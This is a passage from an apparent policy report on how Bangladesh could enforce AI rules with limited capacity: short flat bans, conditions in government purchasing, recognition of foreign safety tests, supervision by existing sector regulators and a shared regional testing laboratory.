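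The lawyers' two main opinions are also less consistent than they seem. If Nigerian institutions are too weak to enforce a European rule, they would still have to enforce a Nigerian one. Okoro and colleagues mention a case that suggests these institutions can enforce European-style rules. In 2024 Nigeria's data protection authority fined a large bank hundreds of thousands of dollars under a privacy act that borrows a good deal from the GDPR.

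A weak regulator needs simple rules, whether they are local or foreign. Vietnam wrote its own list of 46 high-risk systems, and an official can check most products against it in minutes. Kenya's drafters also added requirements of their own, including annual reports and job assessments, but these would give the proposed Commissioner more work than the European categories alone. Some foreign rules are simple too, such as a ban on social scoring, which takes one sentence to write.

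Copying foreign rules saves drafting work, but drafting is where Bangladesh needs the least help. Foreign judgments are more valuable, because a judge in Dhaka deciding a first case can read how a European court interpreted the same words. Foreign test results could be more valuable still, since engineers are scarce and some of the results apply everywhere. A poor country may therefore gain more from borrowing European regulators' evidence than from borrowing the duties companies must meet.

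Complex duties that nobody enforces also do harm. Chowdhury and Das argue that such duties lead citizens to believe they are protected when they aren't. Honest companies may pay to comply while their competitors ignore the law. Md Ashraful Goni, a Bangladeshi academic in New York whom Hasan quotes, warned that impact assessments and centralised oversight could burden young companies if the state lacked the technical capacity to run the system.

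Unenforced rules are also dangerous in a country with a record of political prosecutions. If almost every company and newspaper breaks some duty, officials can choose whom to punish. Hasina's government used its Digital Security Act to arrest journalists and silence opponents, as Wasif recounts. A long AI law with vague duties and few inspectors could let a future government choose its targets in a similar way. This is a strong reason to keep the rules short and precise, whether Bangladesh copies them or writes its own.

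The World Bank's 2026 framework for AI in developing countries is titled "adopt, adapt, advance". According to MEA Tech Watch, the Bank recommends that Bangladesh mostly use existing AI and adjust it to local needs, and warns that weak governance and poor data can undermine the results. The framework concerns technology, but the same order would also suit regulation. A government could adopt a clear foreign ban unchanged, adapt a foreign test to its own languages, and postpone complex duties until it has people to check compliance.

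### Flat bans

Enforcing a ban requires evidence, but no technical standards or impact assessments. A journalist with a leaked contract may be able to supply that evidence, and a court can act on it without waiting for a regulator. Bangladesh's Supreme Court has allowed organisations to sue in the public interest since the 1990s, so a group like Kenya's Katiba Institute could sue to enforce a ban.

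How much work a ban saves depends on its wording. Wasif says the draft prohibits real-time biometric surveillance in public places, which a judge can apply by finding out whether cameras match faces as people walk past. Hasan describes the same ban as covering "indiscriminate" biometric surveillance. Under that wording, police could argue that they were using any given camera network to look for particular suspects, and the judge would have to assess how they used it.

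Bans suit only a few practices. AI systems for credit scoring and medical diagnosis can help or harm people depending on how well they work, so banning them would mean losing the benefits too. A ban also cannot make up for judges who are afraid to rule against the police.

### Conditions in public purchasing

Governments buy much of the AI that affects the poor, so they can set conditions on it as buyers without passing a law. *Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh* (2026), by Policzer, Mohamed and Moriarity, master's students at McGill University in Canada, recommends that the state buy only systems that work in Bangla, regional dialects and minority languages, with accuracy figures for each. It also recommends assessing the impact of government systems before and after launch.

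If the health ministry wanted a chatbot to answer pregnant women's questions, it could ask nurses to write 500 test questions, some in Bangla and some in Chittagonian or Sylheti. It could state in the tender that a chatbot would fail if more than ten of its answers (2%) were dangerous. Two nurses marking 100 answers a day each would finish in two and a half days. The ministry could hold back a fifth of the price until the chatbot passed, and repeat the test after every major update.

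Enforcing AI safety rules through government contracts uses skills the ministry already has, and withholding payment is quicker than suing for a fine. A Californian company that would ignore a Bangladeshi regulator has to meet the terms if it wants the contract. Small local suppliers might do well because they know the dialects.

But purchasing rules do not apply to private lenders or employers. They also rely on the buying office to want a system that works well for the public. An office with other aims can set an easy test or ignore the results. Publishing the tests and giving people somewhere to complain would help. Only 38% of rural Bangladeshis are online, so a complaints website would miss most of them. Policzer and colleagues suggest working through community organisations that people already trust, whose staff could pass complaints on.

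### Recognising foreign safety tests

A government can accept another country's tests instead of repeating them, as medicines regulators regularly do. The World Health Organization shares its detailed assessments of some medicines with national regulators, which still make their own decisions but can approve the medicines faster.

For AI, recognition would work best for risks that are much the same everywhere. If European or American evaluators have shown that a frontier model refuses to help with biological weapons, officials in Dhaka would gain little from repeating the tests, except to check that the model also refuses in Bangla. Bangladesh could require developers to supply the evaluators' results as a condition of selling to the state.

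Recognising EU assessments would work less well for high-risk systems. The EU's obligations for these systems have not taken effect, so there are no routine assessments to recognise yet. Once the obligations apply, many providers will assess their own products, and a foreign regulator that accepted the paperwork would be relying on the provider's own judgement that it had complied.

Results may also not hold across populations. Okoro and colleagues cite the cancer platform Hurone AI, where models built on Western data performed poorly for African patients until developers retrained them on local data. A credit model trained on German bank accounts may likewise be useless for a Bangladeshi street trader who is paid in cash, whereas a pill works in much the same way in Dublin and Dhaka. A sensible rule would accept foreign evidence on security and on how the system was built, but require a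 new test of accuracy on local people.

### Using existing regulators

Bangladesh's draft made ministries responsible for supervising AI in their own sectors. Wasif notes that the World Bank also recommends this for countries with limited capacity. For a central bank that already inspects lenders, the extra work is small. If questions about credit-scoring software add one day to a ten-day inspection, the bank needs a tenth more inspection time but no new building, director or statute.

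Seven regulatory bodies fit poorly with this advice, because each would need a head, a budget and an agreement with the others about who handles what. Chowdhury and Das want one well-funded regulator with real authority, which seems at odds with leaving the work to ministries. The two ideas can be compatible if the regulator employs the few available engineers and lends them to inspectors in each sector.

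The approach is weakest where the ministry itself uses the AI system. A health ministry that runs public hospitals would be supervising its own software, and an interior ministry would be supervising its own police. Those uses need an outside supervisor, and a small independent regulator would do more good by focusing on them than by checking private companies that the central bank can inspect.

### Sharing a regional body

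Countries could also share the engineers. A testing laboratory with 20 specialists at $50,000 each would cost $1 million a year in salaries. If ten countries split the cost, each would pay $100,000. A country acting alone could hire only two specialists for that amount. The shared laboratory could test a model once and publish the results for all ten.

Regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines jointly in 2013, but each country still decides whether to license them. A shared AI laboratory could divide the work in the same way. It would do the technical testing, and national authorities would handle inspections and penalties, because foreign officials have no authority to seal an office in Dhaka.

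Bangladesh does not have an obvious group of partners. South Asia's regional organisation, SAARC, held no summit for more than a decade after 2014, largely because of the conflict between India and Pakistan. In August 2026 Bangladesh decided to join the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an observer, according to BSS's *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026). China proposed that organisation, and members that rely on it for tests would need to know whether it would publish a bad result for a Chinese model. The same question would arise about an American or European laboratory testing models from its own country. A group of states that build no frontier models would have less reason to protect a developer, but it would have to raise the $1 million itself.
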